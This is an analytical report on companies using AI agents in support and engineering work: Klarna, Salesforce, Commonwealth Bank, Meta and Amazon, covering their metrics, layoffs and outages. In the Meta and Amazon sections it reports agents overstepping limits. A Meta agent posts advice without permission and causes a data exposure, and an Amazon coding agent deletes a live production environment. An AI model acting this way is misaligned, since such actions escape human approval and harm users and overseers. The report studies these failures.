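In the original set-up, the instruction to send the survey was a sentence in the text given to the model before it acts, along with its other instructions and the conversation so far. The model usually follows such an instruction, but nothing forces it to. With a trigger, the model no longer decides whether to send the survey. Ordinary program code sends it whenever a particular event happens, such as a case changing to "closed".

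If a model follows each instruction 99% of the time and its misses are independent, it will follow all the instructions in a ten-instruction conversation only about 90% of the time. Models have improved since these reports, so the miss rate is probably lower now, but a company with millions of conversations will still notice a small one. A working trigger reduces the miss rate for its own step to practically zero.

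A similar safeguard could protect the shop in the £140 boots example. The model would read the customer's message and identify it as a refund request. Code would then check the date against the return deadline and the amount against a limit. Only the code could release the money, so a customer could not talk the system into refunding £1,400.

The shop would lose some flexibility in return, because someone has to foresee each case and write a rule for it. If nobody adds the holiday extension to the code, the system will turn down every customer who relies on it, while a model with access to the notice on the shop's website might have got many of those cases right. Such errors are easier to find and fix because they happen every time, but until someone finds them, they affect every customer the missing rule should cover.

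Fixed rules also depend on what the model passes to them. If a customer writes that the sole came off a shoe after a week and the model records an ordinary return instead of a defect, the code will run correctly but apply the wrong policy. Fixed rules also can't judge when a message would be tactless. An automatic survey will ask a customer to rate the conversation in which they reported a death in the family, unless a programmer has written an exception for that case. Each added rule makes the system a little more like the scripted chatbots that language models were supposed to improve on.

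Salesforce says it deliberately combines a model with fixed rules, and that this is standard in the industry, particularly for high-stakes actions. This is sensible for payments, and it is unfair to call it a retreat from AI. But sending a survey is low-stakes and one of the simplest tasks an agent can be given. If the agent needed a trigger to do it, the company had good reason to check the agent's other instructions too.

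The extra checking requires more staff. Zachary Stauber, who leads the team that runs Agentforce on Salesforce's help site, needed to double the size of the group that checks its answers for quality, and found candidates among the company's support engineers. Salesforce presents this as a story about careers, but it also means that some people who used to handle support requests now check the software that took over that work.

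### Commonwealth Bank's 45 redundancies

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) planned a much smaller cut but had to withdraw it within weeks. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. The bank tied 45 of them to a new AI voice bot on its customer inquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. Public descriptions of the bot mention simple queries and don't show whether it could do anything in a customer's account, so it may have been closer to a chatbot than an agent.

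The bank's own figure looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five people on a 38-hour week work 1,710 hours. To fill that time, 2,000 calls would have to take about 51 minutes each. If a simple call takes ten minutes, the bot was saving the work of about nine people. The bank may have expected the bot to improve, or had other reasons for choosing 45, but a manager could have done this calculation before the bank issued redundancy notices.

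Staff disputed that there were fewer calls. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, members said that call volumes were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, and said the bank refused to be open about its call numbers.

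The bank reversed the job cuts on 21 August and told Information Age that its initial assessment had been wrong. It also conceded that workloads had increased, and its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said it had apologised to the staff, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which relays a report in the Australian Financial Review. The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for several months.

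The union's evidence was testimony from members whose jobs were at risk, and its statements include no call counts. The bank's admission is more persuasive because making it was against the bank's interests.

On the public evidence, the bank's mistake was to treat the calls that the bot had removed as a fall in the total. If the bot took 2,000 calls a week while the total rose by 3,000, the bank's claim would be true, but staff would still have 1,000 more calls to answer. The bank didn't admit that the bot worked badly. Some customers may have given up on the bot and rung again, but the bank's admission doesn't mention that.

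The dispute lasted weeks, and the bank had no need to rehire the workers because they were still in their jobs. Later retellings have been more dramatic. CX Today wrote that customers flooded the bank with unresolved issues and that it was rehiring staff within days. The bank offered the workers a choice of staying in their roles, moving elsewhere in the bank or leaving, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* adds that those who left would receive a payment. The team may therefore still have shrunk, but by the workers' own choice. The reversal concerned the 45 roles tied to the bot, and the union's wider dispute with the bank continued, with another hearing due on 25 August.

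The error came to light quickly because the workers who would have lost their jobs were still answering the phones and had a union that could take their account to a tribunal. Klarna's contractors were in a much weaker position, because if an outsourcing company had moved them to another client, they would not have been there to notice the queue getting longer.

### What the scores leave out

All three companies produced the figures that they relied on, and outsiders had little to compare them with.

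| Company | What it measured | What outsiders could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Full-time equivalents, savings, satisfaction and repeat inquiries | Published accounts, in which service costs rose more slowly than the number of users |
| Salesforce | Resolution rate and satisfaction, for a product it sells | One customer's experience of skipped surveys |
| Commonwealth Bank | Calls removed by the bot | Staff reports of overtime, and later the bank's own admission |

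Klarna and Salesforce both say that customers are about as satisfied with AI agents as with human workers, but the agents and workers don't get the same questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Suppose half of a company's requests are easy and half are hard, and that workers satisfy 90% of customers with easy requests and 70% with hard ones, for an average of 80%. The company then gives all the easy requests to an agent, which satisfies 70% of those customers, while the workers keep the hard requests and still satisfy 70%. The company can now truthfully report that its agent scores as well as its workers, even though the agent is much worse than they were at easy requests and overall satisfaction has fallen from 80% to 70%.

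Comparing all customers before and after the launch avoids this problem. Klarna claims that satisfaction did not drop after it introduced the assistant. If that claim covers everyone who contacted support, it deserves more weight than the claim that the assistant is on par with people. But the figure is the company's own, and its chief executive complained about quality in the quarter it covers or shortly afterward.

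It also matters which people the assistant is on par with. Siemiatkowski says that satisfaction with the workers Klarna now recruits directly is "through the roof". If so, the assistant may have matched only the contractors, and he says Klarna focused too much on cost when choosing them.

Satisfaction scores only include customers who receive a survey and answer it. The home security company's agent failed to send some surveys, which made the scores less reliable for detecting its mistakes. No one has said which conversations it missed. If they were mostly the long and confused ones, the scores would have overstated how satisfied customers were.

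Surveys also usually arrive too soon, just after the conversation, when the customer knows whether the reply was quick and polite but often not whether it was right. A customer who is wrongly told that a payment has gone through will be pleased until they are charged a late fee. Klarna asks customers whether it resolved the reason for their contact, which is better than counting silence as success, as Fin does with its assumed resolutions. But customers may still answer before they know whether the problem was fixed.

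Klarna's 25% fall in repeat inquiries is more informative, because it depends on whether customers had to ask again. It would not count customers who gave up, however, and might not count those who complained on social media. Klarna has also quoted a net promoter score of 73, which is the percentage of customers who would recommend the company minus the percentage who would not. That score covers the whole company, including many people who have never needed its support.

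A resolution rate has similar gaps. At Salesforce's rate of 63%, the agent left more than a third of questions unresolved, or close to a million conversations if the rate applied all year. In those conversations, the customer needed a person, tried something else or got no answer, and the rate does not separate these outcomes. A password reset and a lost payment also count as one resolution each.

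Companies could find out much more at moderate cost. They could send a random 5% of easy questions to human workers and compare their answers with the agent's answers to similar questions. They could also have an experienced worker check a random sample of closed cases against account records a month or two later, when a wrong refund or missed payment would show up. Klarna already records the cause of every complaint and looks for trends. If it published how many complaints began with the assistant's answers and how many with a person's, outsiders could judge the quality of the work without relying on a satisfaction score.

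## What went wrong at Meta when agents took on engineering work?

Much of the evidence about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, comes from internal documents that journalists obtained, whereas Klarna and Salesforce chose which results of their customer service agents to publish. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on scores of these documents and conversations with more than 20 people. The plan was to give agents much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Meta dropped the second half of the plan in May 2026, hours before it laid off about 8,000 people under the first half.

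### Project OT

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his senior executives drew up a plan called Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, at a retreat in Hawaii in January. Agents would do the work, and smaller groups of "talent-dense" staff would oversee them. Executives worked through scenarios in which many teams shrank by as much as 60%, with some people moving to new units and others losing their jobs. One human-resources executive expected layoffs at least as big as Meta's cuts three years earlier, which had removed about a quarter of the staff. The layoffs would come in two waves, in May and November. Meta would also close open positions and push out people it considered poor performers.

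The new teams began with a pilot that Ime Archibong, a vice-president of product management, announced in July 2025. He set up five "pods", each with two or three engineers, a designer and a set of AI tools, and had them build prototypes in four weeks instead of following six-month planning cycles. In October, a member of his team wrote a guide that proposed the same for other teams. Pods of three to five people would replace product teams of 10 to 20, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder", and layers of middle management would go. By June 2026, at least 11 units had pods.

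In *The Pulse*, his newsletter on software engineering, Gergely Orosz interprets a presentation that Reuters obtained as showing that Meta's leaders wanted one pod to do the work a whole team did before. If four people replaced 15, each would have to do nearly four times as much work. A company can also switch to pods without losing anyone, by splitting a team of 16 into four pods of four.

On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave. The next day Meta laid off 10% of its employees. Staff had known about the layoffs since April, and two days earlier they had learned that the company would move another 7,000 people to AI projects, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

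Meta confirmed to Reuters that Project OT existed, that it had two waves, and that the most drastic scenarios cut some teams by up to 60%. It said that several major units were not part of the exercise, that the scenarios included redeployment as well as layoffs, and that it never intended to lay off 60% of its workforce. Nothing in the leaked documents contradicts this, so it is a misreading to say that Meta planned to replace 60% of its staff. Meta also said that its leaders cancelled the second wave before working out how many people would lose their jobs. Orosz guesses that the total would have been 30% to 40% of the company.

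The 8,000 layoffs are poor evidence that agents had already taken over 8,000 people's work. In April, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, was still describing agents that "primarily do the work" as a vision of the future, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Entrepreneur's *Meta Cut 8,000 Jobs*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the layoffs were meant to offset a $145 billion investment in AI infrastructure. Meta's engineers were using agents in production by then, but the company made the cuts partly because it expected agents to improve.

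### Far more code, somewhat more product

Meta had some grounds for that expectation. In January its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that output per engineer had risen by 30% since the start of 2025, and by 80% among "power users" of AI tools, as Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026) reported.

In June, Bosworth gave employees two figures that were harder to interpret. Code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or upgraded features had risen 36%. Meta declined to comment on these or the other internal figures that Reuters published.

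Part of the gap may exist because the two figures measure different things. Users don't notice most changes to platforms and infrastructure, the shared systems underneath the apps, even when those changes are useful. If an agent spends a night replacing an outdated function in 400 places, it might submit 400 small changes or one large one, but it adds no new features either way. The job may still be worth doing, and perhaps no engineer ever had time for it. But the 220% would also include trivial edits and second attempts at things the agent got wrong the first time.

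The rest of the gap probably comes from the other work that a feature needs. Someone has to decide what to build, design it, review the code, test it and watch how users react. If a feature takes 100 hours, 38 of them spent writing code, and agents make the coding 3.2 times as fast, the coding takes 12 hours and the whole feature takes 74. The team can then ship about 35% more features, almost exactly the increase that Meta saw. The 38 hours is an invented figure, picked to fit, though it is a believable share of an engineering team's time. The example also treats a larger volume of code as faster coding, which isn't the same thing. Even instant coding would raise this team's output by only 61%, because the other 62 hours of work would remain.

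The 36% increase in features over the year was a disappointment at Meta, although it would have been a very good result at most companies. Project OT required a much larger gain, because a team that loses 60% of its people needs each remaining person to do 2.5 times as much to keep its output steady. If AI was responsible for the whole increase, and the number of people had stayed the same that year, Meta could have cut about 26% of them and shipped as many features as the year before. That is a generous estimate, because it ignores the time engineers spent on things that broke.

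### More changes, more incidents

Any change to working software might break it, so many companies ban non-essential changes at critical times. Engineers at Meta wrote in 2025 that code changes were the most common cause of the company's serious incidents, and that changes to configuration (the settings that control how software runs) caused many others. If one code change in 10,000 causes a major incident, a company that goes from 100,000 code changes a year to 320,000 can expect 32 major incidents a year instead of ten.

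Major technical and security incidents at Meta, including service disruptions and possible data leaks, rose 40% year over year. This is bad, but the rise is much smaller than the growth in code would suggest. If code changes caused 40% of incidents the year before, the total number of code changes at Meta grew to 3.2 times its earlier level, and each change was as risky as before, incidents would have risen by 88%. The figures don't show that an agent's change was more likely to cause an incident than an engineer's. On average the changes may well have been safer, perhaps because so many of them were small.

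That matters little to users, who are affected by the total number of failures. Incidents also rose slightly more than features did, so despite the work agents did on its infrastructure, Meta had about as many major incidents per new feature as the year before.

The number of major incidents rose 40% and the time employees spent dealing with them rose 70%, so the average incident took about a fifth more staff time. The failures may have become larger, engineers may have struggled to repair code that no person had written, or the colleague who understood the system may have left. Employees could not spend those hours building features, so the incidents probably also explain a little of the gap between code and product.

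### The warnings and the support bot

Meta's infrastructure teams noticed the problem early. In March, an internal post about the growth in AI-generated code cited "reliability warning signs", according to TechSpot. A post in April said agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

The April warning is about losing an unwritten check, which a count of code changes would not show. An engineer clearing out old test data will usually ask a colleague before deleting several million records, because it feels like a big step. An agent with the same permissions may delete them simply because deletion comes next in the task. The engineer's hesitation served as a check, as did a support worker's sense that something was odd about a refund.

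An incident in March shows that an agent can cause trouble without any special permissions. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for more than two hours engineers could see large amounts of company and user data without authorisation. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* says that Meta rated this Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale. Meta confirmed the incident but told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled". There was nominally a human check, since the employee read the advice before acting on it, but it failed because the employee trusted the agent.

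The failure that the public noticed came in June, when hackers abused a new AI support bot to take over well-known Instagram accounts, including the Obama White House's dormant account. The bot gave them access without properly checking that they owned the accounts. Fixed rules like those Salesforce uses for high-stakes actions would have suited this identity check.

The bot was a customer service agent, so its failure is weak evidence of how well coding agents write software, but AI-written code may have contributed to it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Slow down to speed up*, another piece from Orosz's newsletter, lists code that AI had both written and reviewed among the factors, along with cuts to security teams. A model that reviews code may overlook the same things as the model that wrote it, especially if neither was told to consider attackers. But this is one outside journalist's reading,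 and Meta may know of other causes.

### Agents, or missing engineers?

Within about five months, Meta increased its use of agents, reorganised its teams, frightened its staff and then laid off thousands of them. The order of events makes it somewhat easier to tell which of these caused the problems.

| 2026 | Agents and reliability | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| March | Infrastructure teams warn about reliability; an agent's bad advice exposes data | Reuters reports that Meta may lay off 20% or more |
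| April | A post warns of disruptive actions by unchecked agents | Meta tells staff that 10% will go, and starts recording their keystrokes to train agents |
| May | | Meta lays off about 8,000 people, moves 7,000 and drops the second wave |
| June | Bosworth posts the output figures; hackers abuse the support bot | Meta pauses the recording |

The layoffs came after the trouble that engineers reported in March and April, so they can't have caused it. Most of the 7,000 transfers also came later, although some engineers may have moved before then. Agents were therefore already causing problems while Meta still had nearly all its staff, so job cuts don't explain the whole episode. In the case of the exposed data, we know what the agent did wrong.

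It is much harder to say how much of the 40% rise in incidents, or the 70% rise in the time they took, came from agents. An annual comparison can't show whether things got worse before or after people left. By the end of May, some engineering units had lost as much as 30% of their staff through layoffs and transfers, according to TechSpot. Orosz puts the loss at 30% to 40% for some teams and says they struggled to cope. He spoke to teams whose key engineers had left to produce training data for Meta's AI models, taking knowledge that nobody else had. Such a team would take longer to fix faults even if it never used agents, and it would have fewer people to share on-call duty.

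Some of the disruption also began before the layoffs. Zuckerberg had told executives early in the year to go ahead with the new management structures, so some engineers were getting used to pods while reviewing a large volume of new code. Pod leads ran the daily work without formal authority over anyone, and one complained of having no manager training and no access to performance ratings. A report of layoffs followed in March and the recording of keystrokes in April, which many employees took to mean that they were training their own replacements. In Meta's half-yearly survey, the share of favourable answers fell from 74% to 55%. Low morale could have increased both the volume of code and the number of mistakes in it, because people who expect to lose their jobs may check code less carefully or produce more changes to look busy.

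Evidence from other organisations suggests that Meta's troubles weren't all of its own making. Across more than 500 organisations, the number of code changes going through rose 37% while developers' experience of their work got worse, according to LeadDev's *Meta tried to shrink engineering teams around AI* (2026). Few of those organisations can have lost staff as suddenly as Meta did. But the comparison is limited, because developers' experience isn't a count of incidents and Meta's 220% increase was about six times as large.

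The most likely explanation is that the two causes made each other worse. Agents produced more changes than people could check properly, and Meta then removed some of the people checking them. If so, assigning each cause a fixed share of the incidents makes little sense, because the same faulty change might have done no harm in a fully staffed team. Meta could use its own records to compare units that used agents equally heavily but lost very different numbers of engineers, and to check whether incidents in each unit started rising when the agents arrived or when the people left.

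It is unclear whether the agents' results changed Zuckerberg's mind. The Next Web says he abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology did not deliver, but Paul says Reuters couldn't determine the reason. By 19 May, employees were in revolt, internal data suggested that the agents were falling short, and some investors were asking what Meta had to show for its spending. Any of these might have been enough to change his mind. Bosworth didn't post the output figures until June, so Zuckerberg can't have been reacting to that post, though he may well have seen similar numbers earlier.

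### What has happened since July

Zuckerberg admitted in a June memo that Meta made "mistakes" in its AI overhaul, according to IBTimes UK's *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'*. The company let some reassigned engineers return to their old teams. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) reported that twenty-six employees sued over how Meta chose people for the layoffs.

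At a company meeting in July, Zuckerberg said that agent development over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". Meta's investment in agents had not yet "come to fruition", according to Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*. He still expected benefits within three to six months, or between October 2026 and January 2027.

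His remark was about the pace of progress, and he didn't say that agents were useless. Meta's engineers had shipped 36% more features. His complaint makes sense if the plan depended on agents improving a lot between January and November. Cutting staff based on a forecast like that is risky because the company can't easily get the engineers back if the forecast is off by a year.

The first official news within Zuckerberg's three-to-six-month window was good but vague. In Meta's third-quarter results, published on 21 October, he said "we're seeing velocity across the board" (Meta, 2026). Revenue rose 26% from a year earlier, nearly all of it because Meta showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more for each. Agents may have helped to improve the advertising system, but the revenue figure isn't enough to establish that. The operating figures that Meta highlighted did not include features shipped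 or major incidents, which would be the best evidence of whether July's problems had gone away.

The same results show that Meta shrank considerably even without the second wave. It had 66,775 employees at the end of September, nearly 12,000 (15%) fewer than a year earlier. The May layoffs explain about 8,000 of that drop. The other 4,000 or so must have left without Meta replacing them. In another issue of *The Pulse*, Orosz described a wave of resignations in August, which he blamed on the layoffs and forced transfers. If he is right, Meta didn't choose these departures, and the engineers who can most easily find another job are often the ones a team most needs.

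Experience elsewhere suggests that small teams with agents can work, at least in companies that started small. Orosz reports that a start-up with 70 engineers puts one engineer in charge of each project and says this works well. He also describes experiments at Anthropic and the software company Linear with agents that fix bugs automatically. These agents work better than almost anyone would have expected until recently, but a person still has to review the code before it is added to the codebase. LeadDev recommends teams of five to eight and advises companies to shrink teams last, once the other changes are working. Meta began shrinking its teams while its own engineers were still warning that the agents needed more supervision.

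After the May layoffs, Zuckerberg told staff that he did not expect any more company-wide layoffs "this year". That statement doesn't cover cuts to individual teams, and it applies only until the end of December, a few weeks before the last date he gave for the agents to start producing results.

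## Did AI tools or job cuts cause Amazon's outages?

There is fairly good evidence that AI tools contributed to particular failures at Amazon, and weaker evidence that job cuts did. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved in a few of its service failures between late 2025 and March 2026, but it blames its engineers' mistakes and its own weak safeguards. Some of the engineers blame job cuts. Amazon cut about 30,000 office jobs before the worst outages on its retail site, so the timing doesn't rule out either cause. At Meta, the first warnings about agents came before the layoffs, so the layoffs couldn't explain them.

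### Thirty thousand jobs and the reasons for cutting them

In June 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that as the company used more generative AI and agents, it would need "fewer people doing some of the jobs that are being done today". This was a forecast, since he also said that many of the agents had yet to be built (Valinsky, 2026, *Amazon is laying off 16,000 employees as AI battle intensifies*).

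On 28 October, Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs. The memo to staff cited the need to adapt to "transformative technology". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Jassy then told investors the cuts were about "culture", because the company had grown too fast during the pandemic and needed to be "lean". Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs in January 2026. *Amazon cuts 16,000 jobs in historic wave of layoffs* (Halverson) reports that Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, said, much as she had in October, that the aim was to remove layers of management and bureaucracy. The two rounds removed about 9% of Amazon's 350,000 corporate employees.

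These reasons are compatible, but none includes an example of work that an agent had already taken over, so the layoffs are weak evidence that agents replaced anyone. Amazon also needed money for AI. It planned to raise capital spending from $131 billion in 2025 to $200 billion in 2026, according to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Over the same period, Amazon pushed its remaining staff to use AI. It reportedly wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week (Jacobs, *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*). In The Guardian's *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, more than half a dozen current and former employees said that Amazon tracked their AI use and that the pressure made them less productive. A weekly target gives engineers a reason to try an agent when they are unsure, but they can easily meet it with harmless tasks, so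 it doesn't show that anyone used an agent where they shouldn't have.

### Kiro and the deleted environment

In July 2025, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched Kiro, a coding agent that it uses itself and sells to customers. In mid-December, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to a system that shows customers their spending. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the disruption lasted 13 hours.

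An environment is the set of servers, databases and settings that a service runs on. Engineers often delete and rebuild test environments because this can be faster than tracing the cause of a fault. In production, though, customers can't use the service until the new copy works. The public accounts don't show whether Kiro had been told that customers depended on this environment.

Amazon called the cause "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the disruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), Corey Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, objected to the "one of 39" description because Cost Explorer had gone down for the whole of AWS's mainland China partition, a separate part of its cloud. Both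 descriptions can be accurate if a single region runs the service for the whole partition. Customers there lost access to a billing tool for half a day, but their websites stayed up.

Amazon's explanation depends on how an agent gets its permissions. When an engineer logs in to a cloud system, the system assigns a role, which is a list of permitted actions such as reading logs or deleting a database. An agent that the engineer starts often works under the same login. When the agent tries to delete something, the system checks whether the role allows deletion, not whether a person or a program made the decision. The agent can therefore do everything the engineer is allowed to do, including things the engineer has never done and may not know are possible.

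Employees said Amazon often gave AI tools the same permissions as human operators, according to Financial Express' *Amazon’s AI tool took independent actions, triggered multiple AWS outages, says report*. They also said the engineers in this case didn't need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

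Both accounts can be true, because the outage required both a role that allowed the deletion and Kiro's decision to delete rather than try a less drastic repair. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have typed the same command, but most engineers would have thought hard before deleting a live system. Amazon also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which would be a strong argument if it published the numbers.

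The phrase "user error" also doesn't specify what the engineer did. It is fair if the engineer approved a request from Kiro to delete the environment. If the engineer had let Kiro work without requesting approval, the mistake was leaving it unsupervised, and Kiro made the decision to delete the environment. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests it was unsupervised.

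Nothing in these accounts connects the December disruption to the October layoffs. Nobody did a second check because the engineers' access didn't require one, and there is no report that the usual reviewer had lost their job. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

People often cite two other incidents alongside this one. Three employees said that one of them, an earlier disruption, involved Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers. Amazon first said that this was also user error and that it hadn't affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

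The 15-hour AWS failure of October 2025 took ChatGPT and many other services offline. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that the cause was an error in the system that translates website names into addresses, not an AI coding tool. The failure also happened about a week before the October layoffs, so those layoffs did not cause it.

### Four outages in a week

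On the afternoon of 5 March 2026, many Amazon customers in the US couldn't check out or open product pages. Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about outages, received more than 22,700 reports at the peak, according to CNA's *Amazon largely back up after outage hits thousands of US users*. The outage lasted nearly six hours, and Amazon attributed it to a "software code deployment". It was one of four high-severity incidents on the retail site in one week.

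Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the systems behind the site, told staff that its availability "has not been good recently" and asked them to attend a weekly meeting that was normally optional. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Someone deleted the reference to AI's role before the meeting, Fortune (2026) reported, citing CNBC.

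Amazon responded that only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

The note and Amazon's response contradict each other less than the headlines suggested. The response covered a few outages in one week, while the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, so AI could have contributed to the earlier incidents. The note also referred to AI-assisted changes, while Amazon referred to AI-written code. If an engineer asks an AI tool what to do and then makes the change by hand, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code.

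The deletion is harder to interpret. Treadwell's staff may have looked at the incidents again, found that AI mattered less than they had thought, and corrected the draft. They may also have worried that the note would leak. The original wording still deserves some weight, because its writers were trying to tell engineers how to prevent outages and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the role of Amazon's own products. But it was a draft, and it didn't identify which incidents AI had contributed to.

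The one incident that Amazon connects to AI was very similar to the AI-assisted change above. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated page on an internal wiki. Such pages go out of date when someone changes a system and forgets to update the instructions. An engineer who opens the page may notice that it is four years old or that its author left long ago, but an AI tool's answer can omit these clues and present the old instructions as current. Meta had a similar failure the same month, when an employee acted on an agent's wrong advice and exposed data.

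Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI" because its systems let one engineer's error spread too far. That is a good reason to fix the systems, but the engineer was following the tool's advice, so the tool was one cause. The old page was another, and the missing safeguard made the effects of both worse. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance.

Amazon didn't say in its statement whether this incident was the six-hour outage. "Software code deployment" sounds like a different problem, although an engineer could also deploy code on bad advice. Nobody has shown publicly that AI caused the longest and most damaging of the four incidents.

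### The approval rule that Amazon denies

According to the Financial Times, Treadwell's note also said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* explains that Amazon engineers already reviewed each other's code, but a special approval for AI-generated changes would have been new. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

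Amazon did tighten the rules for important systems. According to Roytburg's summary of CNBC's reporting, Treadwell wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of the systems that most directly affect customers. Engineers working on them had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it.

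Amazon's denial could be literally true if the two-review rule covered every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI. An engineer using AI on the checkout page would still need more approval than before. Alternatively, Treadwell may have proposed a rule for AI-assisted changes that Amazon dropped after the meeting. The first explanation seems more likely because the 90-day reset would have made a separate AI rule partly redundant.

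A rule based on the system is also easier to enforce. Engineers can look up whether a system is on the list, but they may disagree about whether a change counts as AI-assisted if they only asked a tool one question. Such a rule would also cover careless changes that people make without AI. It does need reviewers, though, and Quinn complained that after the December incident Amazon was relying on more human review while laying off thousands of people.

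### Did the layoffs lead to more incidents?

Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units had to handle more "Sev2s" each day because of job cuts. Amazon uses this term for incidents that need a quick response to prevent an outage. The company disputes that the cuts caused an increase in outages.

The engineers could be right even if the total number of incidents stayed the same. Suppose two teams each handle ten Sev2s a day, and Amazon closes one and gives its systems to the other. The remaining team then handles 20 a day. Across the whole company, a 9% cut would leave each remaining person with about 10% more incidents, but some teams must have lost a far larger share of their people. One long-serving employee quoted by PC Gamer said the workload felt "untenable".

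A stronger claim is that the cuts caused more failures. This could happen if tired engineers test less, or if the only person who understood an old system has left. The layoffs may also have made the AI tools' mistakes more dangerous, because an engineer with no experienced colleague to ask is more likely to trust a tool's reading of an old wiki page. But there is no public evidence that this happened in March. The engineers' testimony is anonymous, and they had just watched colleagues lose their jobs. However, they see their own incident queues every day, unlike Amazon's outside critics.

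The dates somewhat weaken the case that layoffs caused the outages. If the briefing note was right that the pattern began in the third quarter of 2025, the October cuts may have made it worse but can't have started it. Kiro's launch in July fits the dates better, but showing that Kiro contributed would require connecting it to particular incidents. The October cuts also fell mostly on middle managers, according to Roytburg, and middle managers don't usually repair software themselves.

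There may not have been an unusual rise in outages. Quinn, who is scathing about Amazon's statements, doesn't think the outages were unusually frequent or severe and says every large company has bad weeks. Treadwell's email is better evidence about the retail site, because he could see its records and told his own staff that availability had been poor.

Amazon probably has most of the data needed to settle this. Its engineers write a "Correction of Error" report after an incident to work out what went wrong. As at Meta, the best test would compare teams, to see how their monthly counts of Sev1 and Sev2 incidents varied with their software changes, job losses and use of AI. The engineers would have a strong case if incidents rose most in teams that lost people but hardly used AI, while the original briefing note would look right if the largest rise was in teams that kept their staff and adopted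 agents. Repair times would help too, since losing experienced people should make faults slower to fix even if they are no more common.

Two details could distort the comparison. Amazon gave most of the people it laid off 90 days to find another role in the company, so some may have stayed on the payroll well after they stopped doing their old jobs. A count of AI-written code would also leave out the incident with the outdated wiki page, because the AI tool only gave advice. To find incidents like that, Amazon would have to ask engineers what they consulted before making a change, or check the tools' logs.

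### What has come out since March

Amazon has had more disruptions since then, but none with a known link to AI or job cuts. In June 2026, AWS customers had trouble with storage, computing and databases, according to IBTimes Australia's *AWS Down Today?*. On 27 November, Black Friday, one outage tracker counted 1,452 complaints about Amazon in an hour, compared with the usual 62 or so, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon Down On Black Friday?*. Amazon hadn't explained either problem when these reports appeared, though heavy traffic would be enough to explain the one on Black Friday.

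Amazon has become more careful about how it measures the use of AI. In October, its senior engineers sent developers a memo, which was published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). They called measures such as the adoption of AI tools or the number of code changes "deeply flawed" and warned that using them as targets could increase costs and complexity. They also told developers to adopt AI as soon as possible, and said that these measures had matched useful results well so far. That may be because AI makes teams better or because the best teams adopted it first.

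*Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Velocity Labs, a team inside AWS, developed and published an open-source AI model in less than a week. This is some evidence of speed but little evidence of how often such work fails in production, and a new product has no existing customers to disrupt.

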